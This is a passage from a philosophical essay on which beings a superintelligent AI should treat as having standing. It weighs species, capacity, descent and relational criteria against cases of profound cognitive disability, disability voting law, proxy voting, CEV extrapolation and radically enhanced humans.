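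Agnieszka Jaworska and Julie Tannenbaum avoid some of these problems by asking what relationships a being can have. On their account, an individual has a higher status than an animal if she is already a person or can take part in certain activities of a person-rearing relationship, in which someone raises her to be a person. A father who "talks" with his baby treats her babbling as her half of a conversation, and by joining in she does an early version of what persons do. An orphan whom nobody talks to has the same capacity, so neglect doesn't lower her status. A child with a severe disability may also be able to join in, even if she never learns to talk. An infant who will never be conscious presumably cannot, so the rule doesn't quite include every human.

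A dog can join in some of these games too, so Jaworska and Tannenbaum need to explain why that isn't enough. Part of their explanation is that the child needs the abilities of a person to flourish. According to Timmerman and Fischer (2019), in *The Problem with Person‐Rearing Accounts of Moral Status*, the account therefore has to borrow a theory of flourishing, based either on the norm for the species or on the individual's own potential. The first kind of theory faces the Superchimp case, and the second faces the difficulty that some humans have no more potential than a dog. McMahan thinks there is no sharp line between the potential an individual has within her and the potential others could add, since each possible case might need only slightly more outside help than the last.

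People can form relationships with machines as well, as Leibo and colleagues' chatbot users do. Kittay could exclude a chatbot because no human mother gave birth to it, but then the reason for excluding it would be ancestry. Jaworska and Tannenbaum's rule does not obviously exclude a machine that learned to reason and keep promises through years of patient teaching. Some philosophers welcome relational views because they are open to newcomers. Delon, in *Relational nonhuman personhood*, argues that animals can be persons through the community they share with us, and uses his own cat as an example. If the cat is a person in this sense, others can wrong it, but it would take a separate argument to show that an AI should consult it about how to run the world.

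### Human or person

The simplest combination gives standing to every member of *Homo sapiens* and to every person of any other kind. Grau recommends something close to this for moral status. He treats being human as sufficient and leaves open whether an animal, an alien or a machine could qualify in another way. The either-or rule includes Betsy, newborn babies, Superman and the uninjured Superchimp, but excludes the cabbage and ordinary dogs.

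These are the answers most people wanted, which is a reason to be suspicious, because anyone can join two rules with "or" to include everyone who meets either one. But many respectable rules have this form. A country may give citizenship to its citizens' children at birth and to foreigners who pass a language test, and few people object, because there is a reason for each route.

The either-or rule is easier to defend for standing than for moral status, because defending it for standing doesn't require a view about whose pain counts for more. For moral status, the human half of the rule needs an argument that being human matters in itself, a belief McMahan still suspects is mere prejudice. For standing, the practical advantages of the species criterion may be enough, since it spares every human a test that someone could rig and gives rival groups a boundary they might accept. The capacity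 half rests on fairness to someone like Emma, who can ask why the AI ignores her.

The same reasons apply beyond our species, though. After its brain damage, the Superchimp is neither human nor a person, so it loses its standing, while a child who lost as much capacity would keep hers. Similarly, if Superman's people settled on Earth, their adults would have a say, but their babies and some of their disabled people would not, although ours would. A rigged test would endanger their children as much as ours.

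A designer could deal with both cases by letting anyone who has ever been a person keep their standing, and by including all members of any species whose adults are normally persons. McMahan allows that someone may keep a moral status after losing the abilities needed to acquire it, which gives some support to the first change. Both changes follow from the reasons for the original rule. Neither would add anyone today unless some animals are already persons.

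These rules are harder to apply to machines, because machines have no species. A company could declare that all its models were one kind, and if its best model were a person, thousands of simpler ones would count too. Limiting the membership part of the rule to biological species would prevent this, and the limit is fair in one respect, because manufacturers can make new members on demand. But a machine that was still learning, as a child is, would then have to qualify by its own capacities, which no human child has to do.

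## Humans with profound cognitive disability

Profound cognitive disability is a medical diagnosis as well as a test case for philosophers. ICD-11, the World Health Organization's current classification of diseases, lists it as a profound disorder of intellectual development. *Recognising Basic Health Literacy Capabilities* quotes the definition, which requires intellectual functioning and everyday skills to both be about four or more standard deviations below average. People with the disorder have very limited communication, can learn only basic concrete skills, and usually need daily support. They may also have impaired movement, sight or hearing.

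ICD-11 places both severe and profound intellectual disability at four or more standard deviations below average, which is a score of about 40 or lower on the usual IQ scale. It separates the two by everyday functioning, because intelligence tests can't reliably compare people who score so low. *Integrating Behavior of Children with Profound Intellectual, Multiple, or Severe Motor Disabilities* describes profound disability more narrowly, as an estimated IQ below 25, and equates this with a developmental age of two at most. Comparing an adult to a toddler can mislead, since a woman of thirty has known people, places and routines for decades.

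Profound intellectual disability is rare. *The recognition and assessment of pain in people with profound intellectual disabilities* puts it at 2% of all people with an intellectual disability, and about 4% in Ireland. If 1% of the world's population has an intellectual disability, a common estimate, the 2% figure gives about 1.6 million people, or one in 5,000.

Few people with profound cognitive disability use words. According to *Machine learning-based classification of the movements of children*, they communicate through sounds, facial expressions, muscle tension and small movements of the body and hands, and these signs often have no shared meaning. One person might stiffen because she dislikes a noise and another because she is excited. Close carers can often read these signs when strangers can't. The signs also vary with the setting, and *An Ongoing Process* reports that professionals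 find them hard to interpret.

How someone lives also affects what she can express. In *Narrowed Lives*, Vehmas and Mietola describe Finnish group homes for adults with profound disabilities, where care workers try to protect residents' individuality and dignity with scarce resources and under misguided policies. In their account, good intentions that fail in practice restrict the residents' lives more than impairment does.

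### What the criteria say about them

All these people have standing under both the species criterion and the descent criterion, without having to be assessed first, because they are living members of *Homo sapiens* with human parents.

Under the capacity criterion, whether people with profound cognitive disabilities have standing depends on which abilities define a person. Requiring the ability to reason about one's own preferences would probably exclude nearly all of them. Some philosophers propose abilities that more people share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* lists several, including the capacities to care about things, to communicate, and to give and receive love. *Profound intellectual disability and the bestowment view of moral status* argues that most people with profound disabilities are persons in the sense that matters morally.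 These proposals concern moral status, so applying them to standing requires a further premise. They also still tend to exclude some humans and may include some animals. The modal, genetic and relational accounts have similar gaps, which the rule "human or person" avoids.

The group philosophers argue about may not be the same as the group diagnosed with profound cognitive disability. In *Radical Cognitive Limitation*, McMahan is concerned with human beings whose mental capacities and potential are no higher than those of animals such as chimpanzees, and at least some of these human beings have been so limited since birth. He sets aside anyone who once had higher capacities, such as a person with dementia. Kittay has questioned whether anyone can be certain that a particular human being belongs in this category, or even what the comparison with animals means.

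McMahan replies that a foetus that has only just become conscious has no self-consciousness, no understanding of words and no ability to reason about means and ends, while an adult chimpanzee has some of each. If a genetic defect or injury permanently stopped a brain's development at seven months of pregnancy, the body could still grow to adulthood. This is a good reason to think that some adults lack these capacities. It doesn't help identify them, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, even direct assessments may miss unusual forms of thought, especially in people who don't speak.

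### The argument from marginal cases

The best-known argument about these people is the argument from marginal cases, a name that many disability scholars dislike because it places some human beings at the margin of humanity. In its usual form it concerns moral status:

1. One being has a higher moral status than another only if it has higher mental capacities of the relevant kind.
2. Some human beings have relevant mental capacities no higher than those of some animals.
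3. Therefore, those human beings have no higher moral status than those animals.

The conclusion leaves open whether people should value the animals more or the humans less. This matters in medical research, where scientists use primates in painful and often lethal experiments for human benefit, but can't enrol a disabled person in potentially harmful research unless she is likely to benefit, the risk is negligible and her legal representative agrees. She has this protection even if she understands the research no better than the primate does.

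Singer's *Speciesism and moral status* (2009) proposes replacing the belief that all human lives have equal value with a graduated view that covers both humans and animals. McMahan also wants views of humans and animals to converge, mostly by changing how people think of animals. He thinks views of humans must change too, because some infants are born without any capacity for consciousness. If killing such an infant is seriously wrong, and only individual capacities count, then killing an animal that could never be conscious is just as wrong, which he finds unacceptable.

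McMahan bases his starting point partly on his students' answers. When he asks why killing one of them would be worse than killing a squirrel, they mention self-consciousness, planning, language and knowing right from wrong. He can't recall anyone mentioning species membership. He also doubts that people believe in equal status as firmly as they claim. If people with the most limited minds were equals, and justice gave priority to the worst off, they would have a strong claim to extra resources, yet he knows of no egalitarian who argues for this. This may show that people's convictions are shallow, but societies have neglected many groups they professed to consider equal.

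Neither philosopher proposes whose wishes an AI should heed. Applying the argument to that question requires the premise that an AI may listen to one being and ignore another only if the first has higher mental capacities. The AI would then have to give a say to both humans with profound cognitive disabilities and animals with similar minds, or to neither group. Moret would include both, and a strict capacity criterion would include neither. A designer who wants to include the humans but not the animals has to reject that premise, and the practical advantages of the species criterion may be reason enough to do so when deciding who has standing.

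### Kittay's objections

Singer and Kittay debated these questions in public in 2008. Kittay objects to comparing people with profound cognitive disabilities to animals at all. The philosopher Alice Crary, who largely sides with her, has traced the history of such comparisons. The Nazis used them in arguments and propaganda to justify murdering 200,000 psychiatric patients. Singer usually replies that he thinks animals matter, so being compared to one is not degrading. Kittay answers that a speaker's affection for pigs does little to soften the comparison for a group that others have long denigrated.

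None of this shows that the second premise is false, because people who mean harm can also use an accurate comparison. But the potential for misuse matters to a designer, because a rule that placed humans and animals on one scale would remain in force after the well-meaning people who wrote it were gone.

Kittay's other evidence comes from life with her daughter Sesha. *Equality, Dignity and Disability* describes Sesha at 33 as a sociable, affectionate woman who loves music and playing in water. She can't speak, walk unaided, or feed, wash or dress herself. She has few ways to refuse anything, and her carers can't be sure how much she understands.

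Soon after Sesha moved into a group home, its director saw a carer wheeling her from the bathroom to her bedroom, wrapped in a towel, close to rooms where male residents and staff might see her. The director thought this offended Sesha's dignity and had the staff convert an equipment room further back in the building into a new bedroom. Kittay admired the decision but wondered how Sesha had felt about being wheeled past those rooms. Perhaps the director had imagined how another young woman would feel and attributed that feeling to Sesha, and even that other woman might not have minded. Kittay concludes that Sesha is owed the same dignity as everyone else however she felt, because a person's worth doesn't depend on what she can do.

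Singer and McMahan can accept every fact in the story, so it troubles them less than Kittay might hope. McMahan grants that if no animal appreciates music, humans who do may fall outside his category, but he asks whether musical appreciation has anything to do with moral status. Crary thinks it is a mistake to demand such a link. In her view, Singer assumes that being human is morally neutral, so he needs some further capacity to give a human life its importance. She and Kittay hold that we see a human being properly only when we look at her with care and involvement, and that someone who looks this way already sees that she matters. But a loving observer may also see things that aren't there, as Kittay suspected the director did.

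Kittay's evidence is stronger for the narrower claim that Sesha has pleasures, attachments and dislikes that a list of her missing abilities would leave out. An AI that took wishes as input would therefore find some in her case, and the people who know about them are her caregivers.

The literary scholar Michael Bérubé brought his son Jamie, who has Down syndrome, to the same 2008 conference and heard Singer and McMahan speak. In a 1994 book, Singer had written that parents couldn't expect a child with Down syndrome to learn a foreign language or appreciate science fiction. *More untimely stuff about disability* (Bérubé, 2008) reports that Jamie loved *Star Wars* and could ask for goat's cheese in French. Most people with Down syndrome have a mild or moderate disability, so Jamie's abilities are little evidence about someone like Sesha. But Singer did confidently underestimate disabled people,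 and a capacity test would depend on somebody's estimates of what they can do.

Bérubé told McMahan that every attempt to exclude some humans from having rights had ended viciously, so people should include every human born, to be safe. McMahan replied that he still wanted to know what made killing someone in the room worse than killing a squirrel. Bérubé's argument doesn't answer that question, but it is much better as advice on choosing a rule for an AI, and it resembles Mostaque's argument against graded tests.

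### Whether equality needs a theory

In *A Moorean argument for the full moral status*, Curtis and Vehmas (2016) admit that they can't fully explain their belief that people with profound disabilities have the same moral status as other humans and a higher one than any animal. The most satisfying theory they know, on which a being's moral status depends only on its intrinsic properties, implies that their belief is false. They argue that they may keep it anyway.

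Curtis and Vehmas borrow this strategy from the philosopher G. E. Moore, who answered sceptics about the external world by holding up his hands. The sceptic's premises imply that Moore doesn't know he has hands. Moore is more certain that he knows this than that the premises are true, so he can reject the argument without first finding the faulty premise. Curtis and Vehmas are likewise more certain that people with profound cognitive disabilities have equal moral status than they are of the premises of arguments against it. To show how deeply people hold this belief, *A Moorean Argument for the Full Moral Status* uses the example of human steaks at a supermarket meat counter. Shoppers would be horrified whether the meat came from an ordinary adult, a baby or a person with profound disabilities.

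Roberts objected that someone could defend a belief in ghosts in the same way. In *The Moorean Argument for the Full Moral Status*, Curtis and Vehmas answer that optics and psychology explain why people think they see ghosts, and that evidence of this kind can rightly overturn a firm belief. They claim only that a philosophical theory alone can't overturn one.

Slave owners were also very sure of their superiority. On Curtis and Vehmas's terms, we can undermine a slave owner's belief by showing where it came from, which is easy because he profited from it. Defenders of animals can say something similar, since everyone who ranks humans above animals is human and most of them eat meat. This casts doubt mainly on the part of the belief that ranks humans above animals. The part that holds disabled people equal to other humans is harder to explain away, because most people who believe it don't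 profit from it and may pay more in taxes. *Discoursive humanity as a transcendental basis for cognitive disability ethics and policies* suggests that McMahan's and Kittay's conclusions also rest more on deep convictions about who must be included than on their theories.

But people can be certain of equal status without being certain about standing. Many people who would be horrified by the meat counter accept that a woman with a profound disability does not vote.

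### Disability and the right to vote

Voting law is the closest thing to a record of how societies have handled standing for disabled people, because the state must count a voter's wishes. Article 12 of the 2006 UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities recognises that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, meaning that they can hold and exercise rights. It also requires states to give them the support they need to do so. Article 29 guarantees them the right to vote and lets a voter who asks for help choose who gives it. Neither article makes an exception for profound disability.

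The European Court of Human Rights, which applies an older treaty, has allowed states more freedom. Alajos Kiss, a Hungarian man with manic depression, lost the right to vote when he was placed under partial guardianship, because Hungary's constitution barred everyone under guardianship from voting. In *Alajos Kiss v. Hungary* (2010), the judges accepted that a state may want voters to be capable of understanding the consequences of their decisions. They ruled against Hungary because it had excluded a whole category of people without considering each person's abilities.

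Hungary then let judges decide case by case whether to take away a person's right to vote. In *Bujdosó v. Hungary* (2013), the UN committee that monitors the disability convention found that doing so because of an intellectual disability is discrimination, even after an individual assessment.

The European judges have not gone so far. *Strøbye and Rosenlind v. Denmark* (2021) concerned two men who could not vote in a general election because Danish courts had removed their legal capacity. The judges found no violation, partly because the Danish courts had looked at each man's circumstances. *Caamaño Valle v. Spain* (2021) concerned a young woman with an intellectual disability. A Spanish court had taken away her right to vote because it found that she didn't understand elections and that other people could easily influence her. Her mother complained to the European court and lost, with one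 judge dissenting. In *Anatoliy Marinov v. Bulgaria* (2022), the court again condemned an automatic ban on voters under guardianship, so its position has not changed since the Kiss case.

Some countries have gone further than the court requires. Spain abolished exclusions based on disability in 2018, before the judgment in its favour, and restored the vote to about 100,000 people. France gave the vote back to adults under guardianship in 2019. That year Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a ban on voters who had a court-appointed guardian for all their affairs, partly because it didn't cover people with equally serious disabilities whose families had arranged their care without a guardian.

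The court's and the committee's positions correspond to two of the rules for standing that a designer could choose. The court permits a capacity test if officials apply it person by person. The committee rejects any test, which for elections means counting every adult citizen. The Spanish case shows why the committee's position is attractive. A test given only to disabled people holds them to a standard that other voters don't have to meet, and many of those voters would do badly if asked whether they understand the electoral system or whether their relatives can sway them.

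The right to vote may still change little for someone like Sesha. The United Kingdom abolished its rule against voters who lacked mental capacity in 2006, so a profound disability no longer disqualifies anyone. But England's Mental Capacity Act doesn't let anyone decide how another person votes, so no one can cast a vote for a woman who can't choose between candidates. Similarly, a superintelligence might include her among the humans it defers to but have no choice of hers to record.

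### Helping a person decide

The UN committee prefers supported decision-making. A helper explains the options in whatever form the person can follow, watches how she reacts and helps her express a choice that remains hers. In 2014 the committee added that when nobody can discover a person's will even after serious efforts, others should act on the best interpretation of her will and preferences rather than on their own idea of what is good for her.

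This could work well for decisions close to Sesha's own experience, such as where she lives, who looks after her and how often she hears music. An AI might do it better than most people. Researchers already use machine learning to classify the movements of children with profound or severe disabilities, and a superintelligence could study Sesha for years and learn what each of her sounds tends to mean.

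Leslie Francis and Anita Silvers would have helpers do more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they compare a trustee to a prosthetic arm. Just as the arm does some of the work of the missing limb, a trustee can do some or all of a person's thinking by drawing out her attitudes and preferences and building them into a conception of a good life. The comparison is convincing as long as the person supplies some of the thought. If the trustee supplies all of it, it is hard to see why the result should count as her thinking. Trustees might also do this for a clever dog, so the method can't explain why the AI should consult Sesha and not the dog without a prior rule of membership.

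Most of a superintelligence's decisions would also be far from daily life. Sesha can show that she enjoys water, but no amount of patient help is likely to reveal a view on whether people should settle other planets.

### Voting on someone's behalf

Nussbaum would let a guardian vote for an adult who can't vote even with help. Otherwise, she argues, people with significant cognitive disabilities lose an important feature of citizenship. Bérubé, who responded to her at the 2008 conference, has no problem with the idea, though he says many people do. He asked what guardians should do about the right of disabled people "to eat too many donuts and take a nap", quoting the subtitle of an article. A guardian who voted for strict public-health laws might be protecting her ward's health but going against her ward's clearest wishes.

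A proxy needs some basis for her choices besides her own politics. Scanlon offers one when he writes that severely disabled people have reason to want whatever any human being has reason to want, so long as they can benefit from it. On that basis, a proxy could object to a policy that made care homes lonely or left pain untreated. But Scanlon is describing how to justify the treatment of disabled people, not how to cast their votes. His basis doesn't settle most political questions, and on those a mother with a proxy vote in effect has two votes of her own.

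A mother who acts as proxy may have interests that conflict with her child's. She might favour a cheaper system of care that gave her more free time, or oppose a change that let her daughter live further away. Someone also has to appoint the proxy, and a person with no family would probably get an official, who might work for the institution that restricts their life.

Baum suggests that leaving children out may not matter much if their parents have standing, because parents invest heavily in their children's success. The same could be true of Sesha, whose mother has spent much of her career arguing for her. It would not be true of a man who grew up in an institution and has no visitors, and he most needs a proxy.

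The effect of proxies would depend on how the AI combined everyone's wishes. In a simple majority vote, 1.6 million extra votes among eight billion would hardly ever change the result. Under a rule of consent, each proxy could veto anything that affected the person she represented, which would be a lot of power to hold on someone else's behalf.

### Extrapolating a mind that never reasoned

CEV seems to avoid these problems because the AI doesn't need anyone to state a wish, but Yudkowsky's remarks about infants, brain damage and Alzheimer's disease show that it has others. In them, he explains why an AI shouldn't just give each individual what she alone would want. He fears that some minds, extrapolated by themselves, would lack "the moral and social complexity to want to be rescued", as the other 95% of people would understand rescue. An AI that followed individual volitions would take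 nothing outside an infant into account, including her parents' hopes for her, unless the infant's own extrapolated wishes referred to it.

Yudkowsky would extrapolate everyone together, so that other people's wishes also affect what happens to those who can't want rescue for themselves. He doesn't claim to know what the majority would decide. It might let such minds go their own way, or give each of them a private universe. It might also define a range of acceptable minds and require all others to grow into it, much as it might expect a six-year-old to reach eighteen before choosing what to become next. He calls this a fundamental moral question without an obvious answer, and would rather leave it to the extrapolated majority than settle it in the design.

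Rescue in Yudkowsky's sense means something different in each of his examples. An infant would ordinarily grow up, so rescuing her means letting that happen. A man with Alzheimer's disease once had values and plans, and the AI could try to restore the mind that held them, or at least respect what he wanted then. A woman with a profound disability from birth has no earlier self to restore, and ordinary development would not give her the abilities of a person. Rescuing her might mean giving her a mind she has never had.

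McMahan doubts that this would do much for Sesha. He considers a future gene therapy that gives adults with radical cognitive limitations normal abilities. He thinks they would survive the change and that it would greatly improve their lives as wholes. But he also thinks their minds before and after would be so weakly connected that we would have little reason to make the change for their sakes as they are now. On some other theories of identity, the original individual would cease to exist. CEV faces the same difficulty, because an AI that predicts what Sesha would want if she knew far more and thought much faster may be predicting what someone else would want.

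Two of Yudkowsky's measures, "distance" and "spread", suggest a more modest way to include Sesha. Distance is the gap between a person and their extrapolated volition. It is short if they would readily agree with a wish once someone explained it, and long if they would find it incomprehensible. Spread is how unpredictable their extrapolated wishes are. He wanted both to weaken the case for doing something much faster than they weaken the case against it. An AI that followed this rule would give little weight to any view about other planets that it derived from Sesha, because the distance would be enormous. It would give much more weight to wishes that need hardly any extrapolation, such as to be free of pain, to have familiar people nearby and to hear music. She would have standing, but her say would mostly take the form of objections. Yudkowsky described these measures as makeshift, and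 they are only a starting point.

They would also give her little protection against a majority determined to rescue her. Yudkowsky admits that if most people were selfish even after extrapolation, they might vote to disenfranchise the rest, and he refuses to rule this out in the design because he thinks tinkering would be more dangerous. People with profound disabilities also face a risk from a kind majority. Most people regard a severe disability as a terrible misfortune, while many disabled people reject that view of their own lives. A well-meaning majority might decide that no mind like Sesha's should remain as it is, and her few firm wishes could not outweigh those of billions of people.

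A designer could reduce this risk by forbidding the AI to remake anyone's mind against wishes as firm as these, even if the majority wanted it to. The AI would then have to interpret those wishes correctly, and the natural people to check its interpretation are those who know her best. They could catch obvious mistakes, but on anything subtle they would be comparing the AI's guess with their own. After more than thirty years with Sesha, Kittay still says that much of what people attribute to her is conjecture.

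## Radically enhanced people

Using mental ability to decide who counts as human already threatens the status of people with profound disabilities. It could do the same to unenhanced people if other people's abilities rose far enough.

People already improve themselves in ways that seem to trouble nobody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015) mentions eyeglasses, music lessons and meditation. Radical enhancement would take people far beyond the present human range, such as by letting them remember every page they had ever read or live for several centuries. *Weak transhumanism* suggests that an enhancement is probably radical if it starts a serious debate about whether someone's moral status has changed. Some radical enhancements wouldn't start that debate, because an ability such as running at 100 miles an hour would be no reason to think someone had a higher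 moral status.

Nothing on sale in 2026 comes close to producing radically enhanced people. Parents who use IVF can pay companies such as Herasight and Nucleus Genomics to rank their embryos by predicted intelligence, but the gains are small. In 2019, researchers led by Shai Carmi at the Hebrew University estimated that the best of ten embryos would score about 2.5 IQ points above the average one. Much larger gains would need repeated rounds of selection, in which scientists grow eggs and sperm from the chosen embryos and combine them to make the next batch. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated in 2014 that ten rounds might add as much as 130 points, if genetic predictions became far more accurate. Scientists have bred mice, but not humans, from eggs grown in the laboratory.

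Editing an embryo's DNA is riskier, and many countries forbid starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited in the hope of protecting them from HIV, and a Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison. Start-ups have returned to the idea. Preventive, in San Francisco, announced in 2025 that it had raised 30 million dollars, and Manhattan Genomics launched the same year. Both say they want to prevent disease. Editing for intelligence would be much harder than correcting a single faulty gene, because thousands of genetic variants affect intelligence, nearly all of them only slightly.

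Adults can buy headsets that pass a weak electric current through the scalp, but studies have found conflicting evidence on whether these improve memory or attention.

### When enhancement ends interbreeding

Humans normally have 46 chromosomes in 23 pairs, and each parent passes on one chromosome from every pair. Engineers who wanted to add many new genes might put them on an extra pair to avoid disturbing the existing genes. A woman with the extra pair would have 48 chromosomes, and her child with an unmodified man would have 47. The child might be healthy, but a chromosome without a partner can disrupt the making of eggs and sperm. Horses have 64 chromosomes and donkeys 62, and their offspring, mules, have 63 and are almost always sterile.

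A different number of chromosomes isn't always enough to separate two groups. Przewalski's horse, a wild horse from Mongolia, has 66 chromosomes and the domestic horse has 64, yet they can have fertile foals together. How the genes are arranged matters too. If engineers also swapped segments between two chromosomes, and a person with the swap had a child with someone without it, about half of that child's eggs or sperm would have some genes missing or duplicated. With ten such swaps, each between a different pair of chromosomes, only about one egg or sperm in 1,024 would have a complete set. The enhanced and the unenhanced could still have children together, but those children would have very few children of their own.

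Two populations separated in this way would be two species under Mayr's definition. A biologist who grouped animals by overall genetic similarity would probably still count one, because the enhanced people's genomes would be almost identical to everyone else's. Whether the species criterion included the enhanced people would therefore depend on which definition of species the designers used.

Gradual change makes this worse. *Weak transhumanism* describes reaching radical enhancement through moderate steps over several generations. Each generation might be able to have children with the one before, while the tenth could not have children with unenhanced people. Ensatina salamanders show a similar pattern across space. They live in a ring around California's Central Valley, and neighbouring populations interbreed, but the two forms that meet at the southern end seldom do. *Rethinking our Assumptions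 about Moral Status* mentions such ring species as a further difficulty for anyone who bases moral status on species. An AI that based standing on species would have to stop counting people at some generation, and biology would not determine which one.

The capacity criterion includes all enhanced people who have the abilities of a person. The rule "human or person" includes them too. But if they had become a separate species, the rule would leave out their newborn babies, as it would Superman's, unless the designers extended it.

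The descent criterion includes all radically enhanced people, including gene-edited babies. Mostaque holds that altering a child isn't authoring her, and compares editing her genes to raising her, since parents don't come to own a child by shaping her character.

His account is less secure when engineers change more genes, because he doesn't say how many changes turn editing into authoring. For a being whose genome is wholly written, his test is whether a maker has set its purposes and still has power over it. This test also has an unwelcome result.

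Suppose a company composed a girl's genome, designed her to enjoy working for it, and kept the power to switch off her engineered memory if she left. Under this test she would have no say, partly because of the company's control over her. A company could then exclude people from the human community by controlling them tightly enough, which is what Mostaque wanted his rule to prevent.

### Whether anyone could outrank a person

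Enhanced people might also count for more than everyone else. Philosophers have debated this as a question of moral status, so their conclusions don't determine how large a share anyone should have in directing an AI.

In *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009), the philosopher Allen Buchanan doubts that a moral status higher than personhood is possible. If engineers gave a sheep a human mind, its status would rise because it could act on reasons and hold others to account. A woman who already had these abilities and improved them would still be a person, though an enhanced one. Once someone can respond to reasons, others must reason with her instead of manipulating her. Buchanan finds it hard to see what comparable duty a greater ability would create, but he admits that failing to imagine a higher status doesn't prove there is none.

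Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, replies with a distinction from the philosopher Thomas Douglas. Above a strong threshold, no improvement makes any difference, while above a weak one, very large improvements might matter even though moderate ones don't. A language school uses weak thresholds when it sorts students into beginners', intermediate and advanced Spanish. Students in the intermediate class can differ a good deal in ability, but one who improves enough will move up. All of today's persons might be like students in that class, in which case their equal moral status wouldn't prove that a radically enhanced person had no higher status.

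Agar is right about the logic, but he also has to show that an advanced class exists. He argues that we shouldn't expect to describe it. Someone who understands Gödel's incompleteness theorem can work through the main steps of the proof, and in the same way, anyone who understood the reasoning that defines a higher status would already be capable of it. His evidence that a higher status exists is that we already know of three levels: rocks have none, animals that can feel have some, and persons have more. He thinks it unlikely that the levels stop with us, since reasoning can improve without limit. He considers this better evidence than astronomers have for intelligent life elsewhere, because they have only one inhabited planet to go on.

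Three cases are still very few, and the steps between them are the wrong kind for Agar's argument. Each step adds a new kind of capacity. Sheep have feelings, which rocks lack, and people can discuss what they ought to do, which sheep can't. Enhancement, as Agar describes it, would instead make people better at something they already do. It might also bring a new kind of ability, but if ordinary people could never recognise that ability, they have little basis for judging how likely it is.

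*Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* raises a different problem for Buchanan. It defends the view that crossing a threshold changes a being's status only moderately, and that large differences between beings on opposite sides come from how far each is from the threshold. If distance above the threshold counts, a radically enhanced person could be further above an animal in moral status than we are without crossing a second threshold. Buchanan would have to explain why distance matters only below the threshold. Gray disagrees with all of them, arguing that radically enhanced beings would have a lower moral status than ours.

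Agar thinks we should defer to sincere, cognitively superior beings about who has which moral status, just as he believes mathematicians who tell him that 0.999… equals 1, although it still strikes him as absurd. This would defeat the purpose of having an AI defer to humanity. A superintelligence would be cleverer than any enhanced person, so on Agar's principle its opinion about who outranks whom would carry the most weight. People who had chosen deference to avoid living under a machine's moral views would then be living under its view of moral status.

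### What a higher status would cost everyone else

Agar thinks it would be wrong to create "post-persons", his word for beings with a status above that of persons. He assumes they would treat everyone exactly as morality requires, so his objection doesn't rely on the familiar fear that enhanced people would behave badly.

His argument builds on McMahan's idea that protection from being sacrificed comes in degrees. McMahan's *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement* uses the prospect of enhancement to help explain what our own protection rests on. As Agar reports McMahan's view, even persons aren't absolutely protected, since it may be right to sacrifice a few workers at a nuclear plant to save a whole town. A post-person might have more protection, and it could be wrong to sacrifice one to save a number of people even if sacrificing an ordinary person to save them could be right.

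Such emergencies are rare, and Agar worries more about opportunities, such as the chance to develop a medicine through lethal experiments. Nobody may kill a person in such an experiment, however good the medicine, but many people accept lethal experiments on monkeys for human benefit. Agar thinks it more likely that persons are exempt because nobody outranks them than because they can reason. If so, post-persons who fell ill might be entitled to experiment on us, and we would make good subjects because we would be their close relatives. If persons are exempt because they can reason, the arrival of post-persons would change nothing.

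In *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, Douglas (2012) accepts that post-persons are possible but does not accept that creating them would be wrong. Agar expects post-persons to give us little in return for our sacrifices, because monkeys have gained little from medical research. Douglas replies that people often treat monkeys worse than morality allows, while Agar assumes that post-persons would never mistreat us. The right comparison is therefore with a world in which people had always treated animals as they should, and it isn't obvious that animals would be worse off there than in a world without people.

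Douglas also denies that our losses would be enough to make creating post-persons wrong. He imagines a godlike observer who can add persons to a world that has all of today's animals but no persons. Adding them would harm the animals, yet it might still be right because many of the persons would have rich lives. Creating post-persons could be right for the same reason. If they began as ordinary people, they would also gain from the change.

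This reply is most convincing to an impartial observer. People deciding whether to create their own superiors are in the position of the animals, and Douglas gives them no reason to expect to gain. *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* reports a similar exchange in which the philosopher Ingmar Persson accused Agar of bias towards ordinary humans. Agar answered that justice requires giving priority to the worst off, and that ordinary humans would probably be the worst off in a mixed society.

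The same work also covers cases where we don't know whether enhanced people have a higher status. Suppose a rescuer can save either an enhanced man or an ordinary one. If the enhanced man has a higher status, she ought to save him, and if the two are equal, saving him does no wrong. So she should save him even if she doesn't know his status. This argument assumes that his status can't be lower. Anyone who thinks Gray might be right can't rule that out, so for them either choice could be wrong.

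The same reasoning doesn't justify giving enhanced people a larger share of influence just in case they deserve it, because a person can have a higher status without being entitled to a larger say. For example, two patients can have an equal right to refuse treatment even if a hospital should save one of them first.

Even with equal shares, radically enhanced people could have more influence per person than the rest of us, because CEV gives more weight to strong, clear preferences and to wishes that need little extrapolation. Enhanced people would presumably be less muddled, and they would already have done more of the thinking that the AI has to simulate.

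### Wikler's rising threshold

The philosopher Daniel Wikler raises a simpler worry that doesn't depend on anyone having a higher moral status. In *Paternalism in the Age of Cognitive Enhancement* (2009), he starts from the fact that courts take some decisions away from people they judge incompetent, to protect them from mistakes about money or medicine. How much ability someone needs depends partly on the society around him. A man with a mild intellectual disability might run his life well on a farm but get into serious trouble in a city where he has to sign contracts every week.

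The majority builds society to suit itself. If most people became much cleverer, they might adopt contracts, medical choices and forms of investment that no unenhanced person could understand. The enhanced majority could then take these decisions away from unenhanced people for their own good, using the same justification that people use now.

Some invented scores show how this could happen. Suppose that managing one's affairs always takes 60% of the majority's average ability:

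| | Majority's average score | Score needed | Someone who scores 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 100 | 60 | Competent |
| After mild enhancement | 140 | 84 | Competent |
| After radical enhancement | 220 | 132 | Incompetent |

A woman who scores 100 has not changed. By the last row, even someone who scores 130, well above today's average, needs a guardian. People would also have a strong motive to keep up. *Enhancement and Civic Virtue* cites Fukuyama and the writer Bill McKibben on the related fear of an enhancement arms race.

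Wikler is writing about civil liberties, not whose wishes an AI must heed. But a designer who used the capacity criterion would have to set a minimum level of capacity, and an enhanced majority could give the same reasons for raising it.

Fixing the mark at 60 forever seems to solve this, and it suits Rawls's view that everyone above the minimum is equally a person. But it works only if the test measures some general ability. Laws on competence usually require a person to understand the particular decision she faces, so they exclude more people as decisions become harder, even if the wording of the law stays the same. A superintelligence might, from its first day, propose things that no living human could understand. If it had to obtain consent from everyone who understood a proposal, nobody would be eligible to consent to these.

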